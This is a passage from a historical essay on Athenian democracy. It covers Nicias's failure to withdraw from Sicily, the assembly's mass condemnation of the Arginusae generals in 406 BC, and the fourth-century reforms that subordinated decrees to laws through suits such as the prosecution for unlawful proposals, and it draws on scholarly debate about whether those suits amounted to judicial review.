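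Alcibiades escaped on the way back to Athens and went to Sparta, where he advised the Spartans on how to defeat the Athenians. Just before leaving Sicily, he had also betrayed a plot to hand the port of Messana to Athens. Westlake (1958) notes in *Thucydides 2. 65. 11* that the port might have given the Athenians a valuable base. The expedition had lost the general who most believed in it. Lamachus died in the fighting in 414 BC, which left Nicias in sole command of a campaign he had tried to prevent.

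Nicias had spent the first winter at Catana, up the coast, instead of attacking Syracuse straight away. Thucydides reports Demosthenes' opinion that this delay let the Syracusans get over their fear and gave Gylippus time to arrive. Alcibiades might have moved faster. Westlake quotes the commentator A. W. Gomme, who conceded only that Alcibiades would have had some diplomatic successes and attacked more vigorously. His recall clearly weakened the leadership, but he had little experience of command at the time, so the recall is not a proven cause of the defeat.

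In the summer of 413 BC, after an attack on the heights above Syracuse failed, Demosthenes wanted to withdraw the army while it could still leave. Nicias refused. According to Thucydides, he said that the Athenians would never approve a withdrawal they had not voted for. The men who judged the generals would not have seen the situation themselves and would believe any clever speaker who slandered the generals. The same soldiers who now complained of desperate danger would say back home that someone had bribed the generals to leave. Nicias said he would rather die fighting than let the Athenians execute him on a false charge.

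These fears were reasonable. After an earlier Sicilian campaign ended in 424 BC, the Athenians had fined Eurymedon, who was now serving beside Nicias. The vote of 415 BC had given the generals full powers to act in Athens' interest, but Nicias evidently did not think those powers would protect him if he used them to retreat. Besides his fear, he had friends inside Syracuse who urged him to stay, and privately he was undecided.

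When more enemy troops arrived, Nicias stopped objecting to withdrawing and the army prepared to sail. After an eclipse of the moon, most of the soldiers wanted to wait, and Nicias refused to discuss leaving until the twenty-seven days prescribed by the soothsayers had passed. During the delay the Syracusans beat the Athenian fleet and blocked the mouth of the harbour, so the ships that Alcibiades had called a guarantee of escape could not get out. The blockade ended a period of more than two years in which the Athenians could have reversed the decision of 415 BC.

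After losing a last battle in the harbour, the Athenians abandoned their remaining ships and marched inland. Thucydides says that at least 40,000 men set out. Somewhat more than half were with Demosthenes, but only 6,000 surrendered with him. Many of the others may have died or deserted, but the gap is so wide that the figure of 40,000 may be too high. The Syracusans took at least 7,000 prisoners in all, put most of them in stone quarries, and gave each man half a pint of water a day. They killed Nicias and Demosthenes, and few of the men who had sailed came home.

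### The dispute over blame

Thucydides gives two accounts of the expedition that are hard to reconcile. In his sixth book, the voters are ignorant and infatuated. The older men expect to conquer Sicily or at least to come to no harm, the young want to see foreign places, and the poor look forward to pay that will never run out. But in the second book, in a passage written after the war had ended, he says that the expedition was less an error of judgement about the enemy than one of management, because the leaders at home were too busy competing for popular favour to support the first force properly.

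Westlake finds one marked inconsistency between this passage and the detailed narrative, and suggests that Thucydides wrote the narrative within a few years of the campaign and the passage much later. The nineteenth-century translator Benjamin Jowett had already noticed that the narrative shows hardly any neglect of the army. The assembly gave Nicias nearly everything he asked for, but not a successor. Thucydides' later judgement is therefore more convincing about the choice of commanders than about supplies. Either way, the voters bear some blame, since they let Alcibiades sail with a charge pending against him and kept Nicias in command when he was ill.

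Drokalos goes further and calls the expedition a rational decision with a serious chance of success. He compares it with the Roman general Scipio's invasion of North Africa while Hannibal was still in Italy, which historians admire because it worked. The defeat alone does not refute him, but he relies on a theory in which the balance of power between states explains most of what they do, and internal debate explains little. That theory may explain Athens' long interest in Sicily, but it does not easily explain the size of the force, which grew because one speaker's bluff failed during a single meeting.

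The vote was reckless, but little evidence suggests it was impulsive. The Athenians had sent inspectors and debated the matter at two meetings, and the fleet did not leave until midsummer. No one is known to have tried to cancel the expedition in those months. Thucydides says that the danger seemed more real to people when they said goodbye at the harbour than when they voted, but that the sight of so many ships reassured them.

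When news of the defeat reached Athens, people refused for a long time to believe even the soldiers who had escaped. Then they began building new ships, cut public spending, and chose a board of older men to advise them. They were furious with the speakers who had promoted the expedition, Thucydides writes, "just as if they had not themselves voted it", and with the soothsayers who had promised them Sicily. In the debate on Mytilene, Diodotus had complained of the same habit of blaming speakers for the Assembly's own decisions. Those who had vouched for Egesta's wealth deserved some of this anger. But Nicias had told the second meeting that most of the money existed only in talk, and the Athenians had replied by asking him how large a force he wanted.

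## The trial of the Arginusae generals, 406 BC

After the disaster in Sicily, the Athenians rebuilt their fleet and went on fighting Sparta. In the summer of 406 BC, eight of their generals won a great sea battle near the Arginusae islands, off Lesbos. That autumn the assembly condemned all eight to death in a single vote, and the city executed the six who had come home. Xenophon gives the fullest account in *Hellenica*. He was probably in Athens at the time, and he plainly believed that the generals were innocent.

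### The storm and the first assembly

A Spartan fleet had trapped the Athenian general Conon at Mytilene, and Athens and its allies scraped together a new fleet to rescue him. History of War's *Battle of Arginusae, 406 BC* notes that the two main ancient sources both put the new fleet at 150 ships. The Spartan side lost about seventy ships in the battle and the Athenians lost twenty-five. Each ship carried about 200 men, so as many as 5,000 may have been aboard the lost Athenian ships, and only a few of these men reached land.

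When the generals came ashore, Diomedon wanted the whole fleet to pick up the survivors. Erasinides wanted to sail at once against the Spartan squadron still blockading Mytilene. Thrasyllus proposed doing both, and his colleagues agreed. They left forty-seven ships for the rescue under several captains, among them Theramenes and Thrasybulus, both former generals. A storm then prevented either group from sailing.

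The Athenians dismissed all eight generals, but Xenophon does not explain why. Two stayed away from Athens, and six returned: Diomedon, Erasinides, Thrasyllus, Lysias, Aristocrates and Pericles, a son of the famous statesman. Archedemus, a popular leader, accused Erasinides of keeping public money, and a court imprisoned him. The generals then reported on the battle and the storm to the Council of 500, which imprisoned the rest and handed them over to the assembly.

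Theramenes led the attack in the Assembly. To prove that the generals held nobody else responsible, he produced their official letter, in which they had blamed only the storm. They replied that they had assigned the rescue to him and Thrasybulus, but would not falsely accuse the two men, because the storm had made the rescue impossible. Steersmen and others from the fleet confirmed this. The generals had to be brief because they were not given the speaking time the law prescribed. Kapellos (2019), in *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial*, cites an estimate by Harris that defendants in a public trial may have had up to three hours each.

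Even so, the generals were close to winning, and many citizens stood up and offered bail for them. But it was getting too dark to vote, so the assembly put the matter off and asked the Council to propose a way of trying the men. The delay was longer than the night that had cooled the voters' anger over Mytilene, and a festival fell in the middle of it.

### The festival and Callixenus' motion

Athenian families gathered for the festival of the Apaturia, and that year many would have noticed the absence of relatives who had died at Arginusae. Xenophon says that Theramenes' supporters arranged for many people to come to the next assembly in mourning clothes and with shaven heads, pretending to be relatives of the dead. He also says that they bribed a councillor named Callixenus to accuse the generals.

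Kagan and another modern historian, Peter Krentz, doubt the story of the false mourners. The speechwriter Lysias, a different man from the general, attacked Theramenes at length a few years later without mentioning it. Kapellos replies that Theramenes had acted in secret, and that Athens was too big for people to know who was really in mourning. That is possible, but a plot involving so many people would have been hard to hide. Athens also had many real mourners after such losses, and the prosecution may have needed only their grief.

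At the second assembly the Council put forward a motion that Callixenus had drafted. It treated the speeches at the first meeting as the full prosecution and defence, so the citizens would now only vote, tribe by tribe. Each tribe would have two urns, one for guilty and one for not guilty, and a single ballot would decide the verdict for all the generals together. If convicted, they would face death and lose their property, with a tenth of it going to the goddess Athena.

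A man then came forward and said he had survived by clinging to a meal tub. He said the drowning men had told him to report that the generals had abandoned the bravest defenders of their country. Nobody could check his account, and it had no bearing on whether the storm had prevented a rescue.

### How the safeguards failed

Athens had several ways to stop such a motion. The Council should have rejected it, since the assembly had asked for a method of trial, but Callixenus had persuaded most of his fellow councillors to propose a verdict without a trial.

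Euryptolemus, a relative of Pericles, and some others then served a summons on Callixenus for making an unlawful proposal. This should have suspended his motion until a jury had ruled on it. Some citizens applauded, but most, Xenophon writes, shouted that it would be an outrage to stop the people "from doing whatever they wished". Lyciscus then moved that the assembly judge the challengers by the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the summons. The crowd shouted its approval, and Euryptolemus and the others withdrew it.

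The presiding councillors could still refuse to put the question to a vote, and some did, saying it was illegal. Callixenus went back to the platform and threatened them with the same charge, and the crowd shouted for a court summons against every councillor who refused. All of them gave way except the philosopher Socrates, who said he would do nothing contrary to the law, and the vote went ahead without his consent.

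Lyciscus and Callixenus overcame the legal objection without answering it, by threatening whoever raised it. This worked because both checks depended on particular men who were standing in front of the crowd and could be added to the list of the accused.

Ancient writers disagree about Socrates' position that day. In Plato's *Apology* and Xenophon's *Hellenica*, he is one of the fifty presiding councillors and the only one to hold out. In Plato's *Gorgias* and Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, he is the president for the day. If the president had refused, the others would have had to replace him or wait for the next day's draw. The *Axiochus*, a later dialogue wrongly attributed to Plato, hints at such a delay. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, takes this to suggest that the final vote came a day later, apparently so that more cooperative officials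 could preside. But the *Hellenica* has no such break, and writers who admired Socrates had a reason to exaggerate his role, so he was more probably one of the fifty councillors than their president.

Euryptolemus asked for separate trials and offered the assembly a choice of two existing measures. Under the decree of Cannonus, a man accused of wronging the people pleaded in chains, and if they found him guilty he died in a pit and lost his property. Under the law on treason and temple robbery, a court heard the case, and a convicted man also lost the right to burial in Athenian territory. Either way, each general would have his own day, divided among the accusers, the defence and the vote. Sano observes in *O povo arrependido* that the penalty under the decree of Cannonus was no milder than the one Callixenus wanted. The assembly would have given up only speed, since six trials would have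 taken six days.

Euryptolemus reminded the citizens that they had allowed a full day's defence to Aristarchus, an oligarch who had betrayed a border fort to the enemy. One of the generals facing death for failing to rescue the shipwrecked had himself survived the battle on a disabled ship. Euryptolemus asked the citizens what they were afraid of and why they were in such a hurry. He warned that they would repent if they killed an innocent man, and told them to remember how "painful and unavailing" repentance always is. Kapellos regards the speech as Xenophon's own version of what Euryptolemus said, so this warning may partly reflect hindsight.

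The assembly voted for separate trials. Then Menecles objected under oath, the officials took the vote again, and the Council's motion won. Hansen thought that Menecles was challenging Euryptolemus' motion as unlawful, and it was open to that charge because it had not come through the Council. But such a challenge should have suspended the business, as Euryptolemus' own should have. The legal historian Lipsius thought that Menecles had only disputed the result and demanded a recount, and Carawan finds this the most natural reading of Xenophon's Greek. The officials may have honestly doubted the result of a close show of hands, but they may also have feared the crowd, having just seen what happened to men who obstructed it.

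The assembly then condemned all eight generals, and the six in Athens were executed. The people of Mytilene had survived because the order to kill them took several days to arrive by ship, which gave the assembly time to reverse it. The six generals were already in prison, so the assembly had almost no time to reverse their sentence.

### Diodorus' version

Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BC, gives a different account of how the quarrel began. He writes that the generals accused Theramenes, who defended himself and then turned his followers against them. The modern historian Andrewes concluded from this that the generals had started the recriminations.

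Xenophon records that Theramenes said much the same in 404 BC, when the oligarch Critias accused him of having destroyed the generals to save himself. Theramenes answered that the generals had accused him first. He said he had blamed the storm, and that they had condemned themselves by insisting that a rescue had been possible. Both men were speaking in a quarrel that ended with Theramenes' execution, so neither is a good witness. According to Euryptolemus' speech, Pericles and Diomedon had persuaded their colleagues not to name Theramenes and Thrasybulus in the letter home.

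Kapellos prefers Xenophon, a contemporary, and thinks Diodorus took his favourable picture of Theramenes from Ephorus, an unreliable historian of the fourth century BC. Sano suggests that Theramenes was himself under suspicion and struck back, which fits most of the evidence. Thousands of men had drowned, and the generals and the captains each had reason to blame the other. There may also have been a political motive. Carawan cites a study by Nemeth that found five of the condemned men had ties to Alcibiades, whose group was gaining influence while Theramenes was losing it.

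If Diodorus is right, Theramenes seems to have acted more from fear than from scheming, but the assembly's conduct looks no better. Diodorus too says that the generals had done the city no wrong, that the crowd would not let them speak, and that Callixenus deceived the Council.

### Which law the assembly broke

According to Plato, Socrates told the jurors at his own trial in 399 BC that they had broken the law by judging the generals together, as they all later agreed. Scholars have found it surprisingly hard to say which law he meant.

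Carawan points out that no Athenian statute expressly guaranteed every citizen a jury trial. The councillors had sworn not to condemn a citizen to death without a quorum of the people, and they kept that oath by sending the case to the assembly. Euryptolemus cited the decree of Cannonus and the law on treason to support his own proposal, but he named no law whose wording ruled out Callixenus' motion.

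Most legal historians since Wolff (1970) have held that the motion violated the system of laws as a whole. On this view, the Athenians created the prosecution for unlawful proposals to restrain themselves, much as a modern supreme court strikes down a statute. Carawan doubts this. The crowd shouted that the people must not be stopped from doing as they wished, and Xenophon reports no one giving the obvious reply that the suit existed to stop them. No law yet ranked above the assembly's decrees. Carawan argues that "unlawful" still meant contrary to custom, and that such suits targeted officials who abused their power over someone weaker. Callixenus, a councillor, fitted that description. Euryptolemus did something new by applying the same standard to the people themselves.

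Others believe there was a definite law. Kapellos follows Harris, who collected evidence for a rule that nobody should die without a proper trial, and rejects Mehl and Hamel's argument that the procedure broke no law. The evidence for a custom is stronger than the evidence for a statute. Mass sentences had precedents, however. Carawan mentions that some years earlier the Athenians had executed all but one of a board of treasurers before proof of their innocence emerged.

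The crowd's claim was therefore arguable in 406 BC, though brutal. A citizen who wanted to resist it could appeal to how Athenians usually treated the accused, but not to a written rule that everyone agreed outranked a vote.

### Whether the people acted in anger

The assembly's one determined modern defender, Gish (2012), argued that the affair lasted many days and involved at least seven votes, so it was neither hasty nor the work of a mob. Oligarchs had overthrown the democracy only five years before, and in his view the people were defending it against generals they suspected of disloyalty. He also relied on the speechwriter Lysias, who in 403 BC reminded a jury of the generals' punishment with apparent approval.

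Sano accepts that using legal forms at all showed some control over anger, and that Archedemus, the first accuser, was a leader of the democrats. But she replies that the number of meetings matters less than the citizens' refusal, at the last one, to allow a few more days. She compares the wish to punish at once with Cleon's speech on Mytilene, and notes that Greek writers regularly described remorse as following an act of anger. She adds that the Athenians would look worse if they had acted in cold blood.

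Lysias's speech offers Gish only weak support. Lysias was prosecuting Eratosthenes, one of the Thirty, the oligarchs who had ruled Athens in 404 and 403 BC and killed many citizens. He argued that a city which had executed victorious generals could hardly spare such a man. Kapellos shows how much Lysias left out, including Callixenus, the threats and the Athenians' later regret, and points out that Lysias, as a resident foreigner, had good reason not to tell Athenian jurors that the people had done wrong.

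The case that the voters deliberated is stronger than for most angry crowds, since they heard Euryptolemus give a full speech against the motion and a majority, or close to one, briefly sided with him. But they did not hear a proper defence from the accused, and before Euryptolemus spoke they had watched every earlier objector except Socrates back down under threat.

### Regret and the punishment of the proposers

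Xenophon says that the Athenians repented "not long afterwards" and voted to bring complaints against Callixenus and four others for deceiving the people. Under this procedure the assembly made a preliminary finding and a court then tried the case. The five had to provide sureties, who confined them until the trial. Xenophon does not name the other four, but Kapellos suggests that they were Archedemus, Lyciscus, Menecles and Timocrates, the man who had proposed jailing the generals.

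The Athenians' regret is better evidence of impulsiveness if it began before they lost the war. The Historian's Hut's *The Political and Criminal Descent of Callixenus* (2020) partly links the change of mood to the failing war effort. Kapellos, however, finds signs of second thoughts in Aristophanes' *Frogs*, a comedy first performed early in 405 BC, months before the final defeat. That would make the regret fairly good evidence, since no new facts about the storm had come to light, though weaker than the evidence from Mytilene, where the Athenians changed their minds overnight.

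Kapellos infers from Plato that the Athenians passed a formal decree declaring the executions illegal, but Plato's words may mean only that everyone came to think they were illegal.

The charge of deception understated the voters' responsibility. If men did pose as mourners, they deceived the citizens, and the man with the meal tub may have done so too. But the citizens had heard witnesses describe the storm, and Euryptolemus had warned them that they might kill innocent men and regret it. The *Constitution of Athens* nonetheless accepts their excuse, saying that men who stirred up their anger had deceived them. As far as is known, Theramenes, who had begun the attack in the assembly, was not charged. Kapellos attributes this to Theramenes' silence after the first meeting.

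The five escaped before trial in 404 BC, during the factional fighting in which the popular leader Cleophon died. Diodorus mentions only Callixenus and, in a passage quoted by The Historian's Hut, says that he was put in chains "without being allowed to speak in his defence". If so, the Athenians treated him much as he had treated the generals. Callixenus returned with the democrats in 403 BC, when an amnesty protected him from prosecution, but everybody hated him and he starved to death. The *Suda*, a Byzantine encyclopedia, adds that people would not share water or fire with him.

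The prosecutions came too late to save the generals. They might have deterred later speakers from misleading the assembly, but the men who had voted for the executions faced no penalty.

### The defeat of 405 BC

In 405 BC the Spartan commander Lysander captured almost the whole Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont, and Athens surrendered the following year. History of War suggests that the executions may have contributed, because they removed able commanders and deterred others. Livius' *Aigospotamoi (13)* instead treats them as a symptom of Athenians' existing lack of confidence in their own side, which it argues helped Lysander as much as his tactics did.

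The loss of commanders is the more concrete argument, but much of it depends on the dismissals, which came before the trial. When the Athenians removed the victors of Arginusae, they chose Adeimantus and Philocles, two of the generals who later commanded at Aegospotami. An acquittal would not have reversed that choice, but it would have allowed voters to elect the six again for the following year, and Kapellos considers the men who commanded in 405 BC incompetent.

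The effect of fear on later commanders is harder to trace. Nicias had already stayed too long in Sicily partly because he feared a trial, and the execution of the six must have made other generals more nervous. But Xenophon does not attribute any decision by the commanders at Aegospotami to fear of a trial. The *Constitution of Athens* reports that the Spartans offered peace after Arginusae and that Cleophon persuaded the people to refuse it. If that is right, the refusal probably harmed Athens more than the executions did, since peace would have prevented Lysander from capturing the fleet.

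## The limits Athens put on its assembly after 403 BC

After Athens surrendered in 404 BC, the Thirty ruled the city with Spartan support. When the democrats recovered power the next year, they kept the assembly but reduced its powers. It could no longer make permanent laws on its own, and its decrees now ranked below the laws. The Athenians enforced that ranking with the same suit that had failed to protect the Arginusae generals.

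Both recent coups had gone through the assembly. In *Why do democracies decay?* (Engelsberg Ideas), the political theorist Daniela Cammack describes the first, in 411 BC. The conspirators held the assembly meeting at a small site outside the city and packed it with their supporters. The only agenda item was to suspend citizens' right to impeach speakers or prosecute them for unlawful proposals. A democratic leader had recently been killed, and when someone then proposed abolishing the democracy, nobody dared to object. The Thirty cancelled the same rights soon after taking power in 404 BC.

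Between 410 and 399 BC the Athenians also revised all their laws, reinscribed them and opened a public archive of them. This made it easier to bring a case, because a prosecutor could look up the text he needed.

### Laws and decrees

Under one law from these years, no decree of the Council or the assembly could have more authority than a law. As Canevaro explains in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, a law was a general rule that bound everyone and had no end date, while a decree dealt with a particular person or situation, or applied for a limited time.

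The laws covered much more than a modern constitution does. Some set out the powers of officials or the rights of citizens, while others dealt with inheritance, a single tax or the running of one sanctuary. All of them ranked above every decree, so a decree that broke a minor rule about a shrine was as open to legal challenge as one that denied a man a trial.

The assembly continued to decide war and foreign policy. After 403 BC, an order to invade Sicily or kill the men of Mytilene would still have been a decree, and the new rule would have blocked it only if it contradicted an existing law.

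### How the Athenians made a law

Historians have had to piece the lawmaking procedure together from speeches and inscriptions. In Canevaro's reconstruction it had seven steps.

| Step | Who acted | What they decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Council of 500 | Whether to put lawmaking on the assembly's agenda |
| 2 | Assembly | Whether anyone might propose new laws at all |
| 3 | Proposers | Publicised their drafts for a month |
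| 4 | Assembly | Set a date for the lawmakers to meet and elected advocates for the old laws |
| 5 | A court | Whether to repeal existing laws that conflicted with a draft |
| 6 | The lawmakers (*nomothetai*) | Whether to enact the new law |
| 7 | A court, if any citizen sued | Whether the proposer had followed the procedure and the law fitted the others |

In its first vote, the assembly decided only whether a problem called for a new law, without considering any draft. Citizens then had at least a month to read the proposed laws, whereas the men who condemned the Arginusae generals had voted on Callixenus' motion at the meeting where they first heard it.

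The suit at the last step was the prosecution for an unsuitable law, which the Athenians created at the end of the fifth century. Canevaro argues that "unsuitable" meant out of keeping with the rest of the laws, which the Athenians regarded as a coherent whole. He cites Demosthenes, who credited the early lawgiver Solon with saying that a man who introduced a bad law was worse than one who circulated false coins. The politician Timarchus and his associates used the suit to attack a law that assigned one tribe at each assembly meeting to keep order around the speaker's platform, but the jury upheld the law.

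Historians disagree about who the lawmakers were. Hansen thinks the Athenians drew them by lot from the men who had sworn the jurors' oath for the year. Cammack likewise describes 500 sworn judges listening to speakers for and against a law, much as at a trial. This view rests partly on legal documents in the text of Demosthenes' speech against Timocrates, but Canevaro considers the documents inauthentic. He believes that sworn jurors handled the repeal of old laws, while the lawmakers who passed new ones were a deliberative body, like the Council and the assembly. Carawan, in *Control of the Laws in the Ancient Democracy at Athens*, identifies the lawmakers as an assembly of citizens who had taken the jurors' oath.

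In Hansen's view, jurors cast the final vote on a law, so men under thirty had no part in it because they could not be jurors. If Canevaro or Carawan is right, the reform may have slowed lawmaking without taking it away from the people who usually attended the assembly.

### The prosecution for an unlawful proposal

The older suit, the prosecution for an unlawful proposal, now applied only to decrees. Athens had no public prosecutors, so a private citizen had to bring the case. He first swore to prosecute the proposer, either before or after the assembly voted, and his oath suspended the decree until a court ruled on it. He also had to submit a written indictment that named the laws the decree contradicted and included their texts.

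At least 501 jurors heard the case. Each year the city chose 6,000 men by lot from volunteers over thirty, and those chosen swore the jurors' oath. On the day of a trial, officials drew jurors from those who turned up and assigned them to courts by another lottery. The Athenians had learned the value of this in 409 BC, when people could still find out in advance which jurors would hear a case, and someone bribed a whole jury.

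A court often heard one case in a day, while the assembly dealt with many questions in half a day. The prosecutor and the proposer spoke within strict time limits, and the jurors voted without discussing the case among themselves. By the middle of the fourth century each juror had two ballots, one pierced and one solid, which looked the same when he held them between finger and thumb. He dropped the one he wanted to count into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. This kept his vote secret, unlike a show of hands on the Pnyx.

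A conviction cancelled the decree, and the proposer faced a penalty, which might be a token fine or one so heavy that he would owe the state money for life. A man convicted three times lost his political rights and the protection of the law, and could no longer enter the marketplace or the temples.

The proposer was liable for only a year, although a citizen could ask a court to cancel the decree itself at any time. A year was too short to judge some decisions. More than two years passed between the vote for the Sicilian expedition and the loss of the army. Under the fourth-century rule, the expedition's proposers would have been safe from this suit by the time voters learned of the defeat.

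The prosecutor took a risk too. If he won less than a fifth of the votes, he had to pay 1,000 drachmas and could not bring such a case again. With 501 jurors, he needed at least 101 votes to avoid these penalties. The fine was more than a year's pay for a man earning 1.5 to 2.5 drachmas a day. A prosecutor who dropped his case also had to pay it.

These rules would probably have changed the Mytilene vote the most of the three disputed votes of the fifth century. An oath on the first day would have kept the warship in port, and the Athenians could have changed their minds without a race across the Aegean. But the prosecutor would still have needed a law that the decree contradicted. The reforms would have helped less in a case like that of the Arginusae generals, because someone would still have had to swear the oath in front of an angry crowd.

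### What the penalty did to proposers

*Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) analyses the suit with an economic model of two rival politicians. Both want the status of directing Athenian policy, but they also care about particular policies and sometimes about money. Each citizen votes according to what he expects a proposal to do for him and what he thinks of the man proposing it. Everyone in the model is rational in the limited sense of having reasonably clear preferences about outcomes.

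Under these assumptions, a politician had to weigh what he would gain from a decree against the penalty he risked. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bold decree is worth 2,000 drachmas to him, a moderate one is worth 1,200, and a conviction would cost him 6,000. If the bold decree carries a 30% chance of conviction, he can expect to lose 400 drachmas (0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 6,000 = −400). If the moderate one carries a 10% chance, he can expect to gain 480 (0.9 × 1,200 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 480). He therefore proposes the moderate decree, though he would have chosen the bold one if he could not be prosecuted.

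The same calculation would discourage wise proposals that jurors were likely to dislike. A politician could avoid the risk by getting someone else to propose his decree, and Lyttkens and colleagues think politicians often preferred to do this.

The suit also meant that a contested decree needed two majorities, one in the assembly and another in a court. This made existing policy harder to change, much as a supermajority rule would have. The second majority could differ from the first because jurors had to be at least thirty, which by Hansen's estimate excluded about a third of citizens.

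Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023), in *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, ask how ordinary citizens could safely do a job that modern states give to expert judges. The two dangers they identify are that popular courts might be unpredictable or partisan. According to Lyttkens and colleagues, an earlier version of this work showed that proposals in a direct democracy need not settle on what the median voter (the one with equal numbers of citizens on either side) wants. A small change in the majority can then produce a large change in policy. The partisan danger was that the poor majority would use its power to enrich itself, and that the rich would respond by overthrowing the democracy.

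Carugati and colleagues combine a formal model with historical evidence. They conclude that to avoid these dangers, Athens needed both the incentives that the procedure gave its users and a strong consensus among citizens that constitutional democracy was worth keeping.

Penalties might not be enough to restrain politicians without some agreement among jurors about what goes too far. Suppose, using the invented figures above, that jurors had no such agreement, so that a prosecution had a 20% chance of success against either decree. The politician could then expect to gain 400 drachmas from the bold decree and lose 240 on the moderate one, so he would propose the bold one. A penalty makes politicians more moderate only if jurors are more likely to convict the extreme ones. It is hard to test whether Athenians agreed to this extent, because much of the evidence for their agreement is the civil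 peace that the agreement is supposed to explain.

### Suits between rivals

Hansen collected 35 known cases of the suit between 403 and 322 BC. In 18, the decree gave someone an honour, such as a gold crown, a statue or Athenian citizenship. Five concerned finance and public works, and only four concerned war and foreign policy, the field of two of the assembly's three most disputed decisions. Hansen thought juries might have heard roughly one such case a month. Lyttkens and colleagues used that rate to estimate a total of around 800 cases, out of perhaps 30,000 decrees.

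They suggest that politicians challenged honours in court to measure each other's support. Most jurors cared little whether a man received a crown, so they would decide according to their opinion of the politicians on each side. Each year's jurors all came from the same 6,000 men, so one verdict was a good guide to later ones that year. If 51% of the 6,000 favoured one politician, he had a 68% chance of winning before a random jury of 501. With 55% support his chance was about 99%, and with 40% he would win only about once in 900,000 trials.

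A politician who knew that most jurors supported him could use the suit freely, because he was in almost no danger of getting less than a fifth of the votes. Whenever he lost in the assembly, he could challenge his rival's decrees in court. Lyttkens and colleagues think this made policy more stable, because everyone soon knew who would win, and they regard that stability as an unplanned side effect.

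The arithmetic is sound, but the theory assumes that jurors voted more on the man than on the case. The surviving cases may also mislead us about the suit's purpose. Most known decrees survive on stone, while almost all known suits come from literary texts, and the later copyists who preserved the speeches may have favored those with a clash of personalities. Hansen's own, simpler explanation is that Athenian politicians were often in sharp conflict, and a group that lost in the assembly could try again in court.

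Demosthenes delivered *On the Crown* in one of these suits. In 336 BC a citizen named Ctesiphon proposed that Athens award Demosthenes a gold crown, and Demosthenes' rival Aeschines prosecuted Ctesiphon. The case came to trial in 330 BC. Aeschines raised real legal objections, including a rule against crowning an official before an audit of his conduct, but he and Demosthenes spent much of their time on Demosthenes' career and his policy towards Macedon. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens. His suit had still delayed the crown for six years, so the power to suspend a decree, though useful in an emergency, could also be abused.

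Lanni and Vermeule (2013) give the harshest verdict on the prosecution for an unlawful proposal in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*. They argue that the Athenians designed their institutions to prevent the worst political outcomes, even if this meant giving up some of the best. Such precautions can fail by making the danger worse, by sacrificing too much, or by relying on people who have no incentive to make them work. In their view, choosing officials by lot, rotating offices and sharing them among several men succeeded, but the suit against unlawful proposals "collapsed into futility". They think ostracism, a vote to banish one man for ten years, also failed because it increased the danger of tyranny that it was meant to prevent.

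*Lanni and Vermeule* (2012), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes the pair as saying that the lot kept individual officials too weak to threaten the assembly. A reader objected that the Athenians had transferred lawmaking from the assembly to panels chosen by lot, which seems an odd way to protect its supremacy. The blogger agreed, but pointed out that Lanni and Vermeule present protecting the assembly as only one of several reasons for using the lot.

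Their judgement of the suit is hard to reconcile with the view of Carugati and colleagues that Athens combined popular control with a robust rule of law. The democracy's survival until 322 BC does not show who is right, because the other reforms and the memory of the Thirty may have done as much as the suit to preserve it. "Futility" seems too strong a word for a procedure that could cancel a decree and ruin its proposer. But the known cases offer little evidence that it prevented reckless decisions about war.

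Lyttkens and colleagues think the suit replaced ostracism because the Sicilian disaster drew attention to bad proposals instead of dangerous individuals. But they date the change to around 415 BC, two years before Athens lost the army, so the disaster may explain why the suit became popular but not how it began.

### Whether the courts outranked the assembly

After 403 BC the courts could reverse the assembly's decrees, but the assembly could not reverse their verdicts. Hansen and others concluded that supreme power had passed to the courts and that Athens had become a more moderate democracy. Other scholars, most prominently Moses Finley and Josiah Ober, thought that little had changed, since ordinary citizens filled both bodies. Cammack notes that only nine laws are known from the new lawmaking procedure, compared with more than 500 decrees from the fourth century, so most political business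 evidently still took place in the assembly.

Cammack disagrees with both sides. She argues that the Athenians strengthened the courts to give ordinary citizens more control over politicians, and did not mean to restrain themselves. The *Constitution of Athens* says that when the people control the vote in the courts, they control the state. Jury pay attracted poor men, and a jury was much harder to pack or intimidate than an assembly. After the coups, the Athenians were angry with the conspirators and said that the assembly had acted only because it was frightened and deceived. They had made a similar excuse after the Arginusae trial, when they prosecuted Callixenus for deceiving them.

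This account of the prosecution for an unlawful proposal, which punished speakers rather than voters, is convincing, but it explains the ranking of laws above decrees less well. That rule stopped a majority from overriding a law by decree even when the voters knew what they wanted and nobody had misled them. The voters had therefore limited themselves, whatever their motive. Finley and Ober's point also needs qualifying, because jurors were older than many of the men in the assembly and voted in secret after hearing a single case.

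### Whether this was judicial review

Canevaro argues that the Athenians designed their suits for the same purpose as modern judicial review, which is a court's power to strike down measures that conflict with higher law. The indictment had to name the laws that a decree contradicted, the jurors swore to vote on the charge, and the speakers swore to keep to the point. He treats the design of the suits separately from whether jurors always kept their oath.

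Most of the disagreement is about what the jurors took into account. Hansen regarded the suits as political trials in which legal arguments came second. He also thought that by the later fourth century a prosecutor could attack a decree simply for being undesirable. Yunis (1988) concluded that a prosecutor had to argue both that the decree was illegal and that it was bad for Athens. A speech that Demosthenes wrote against Aristocrates follows this pattern. Aristocrates had proposed a decree making anyone who killed Charidemus, a mercenary commander, liable to arrest and removal to Athens. The prosecutor cited eleven laws that the decree broke, including those that guaranteed a trial for an accused killer, and then attacked Charidemus' record.

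Mark Sundahl tried to settle the matter by collecting all the arguments that relied on a law the clerk had read out in court. Canevaro reports that Sundahl found most of them concerned breaches of procedure or small conflicts with particular laws, and that appeals to broad principle were less common than earlier scholars had assumed. Sundahl first concluded that the laws were too vague for the suits to limit the people's power. He later decided that the suits did limit it, though weakly. Lanni, in Canevaro's summary, thinks the suits had a narrower role, mostly protecting the basic democratic rules for making laws and judging cases.

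Schwartzberg argued that the threat of punishment made existing laws more credible, since an assembly whose membership changed from meeting to meeting could otherwise have altered them at any time. She later wrote *Was the Graphe Paranomon a Form of Judicial Review?* for a 2013 Cardozo Law Review symposium, *Constitutionalism, Ancient and Modern*. In his book, Carawan rejects the comparison with judicial review, arguing that the Athenians recognised no higher legal principle that could bind the people, and that litigants won by appealing to the community's shared values.

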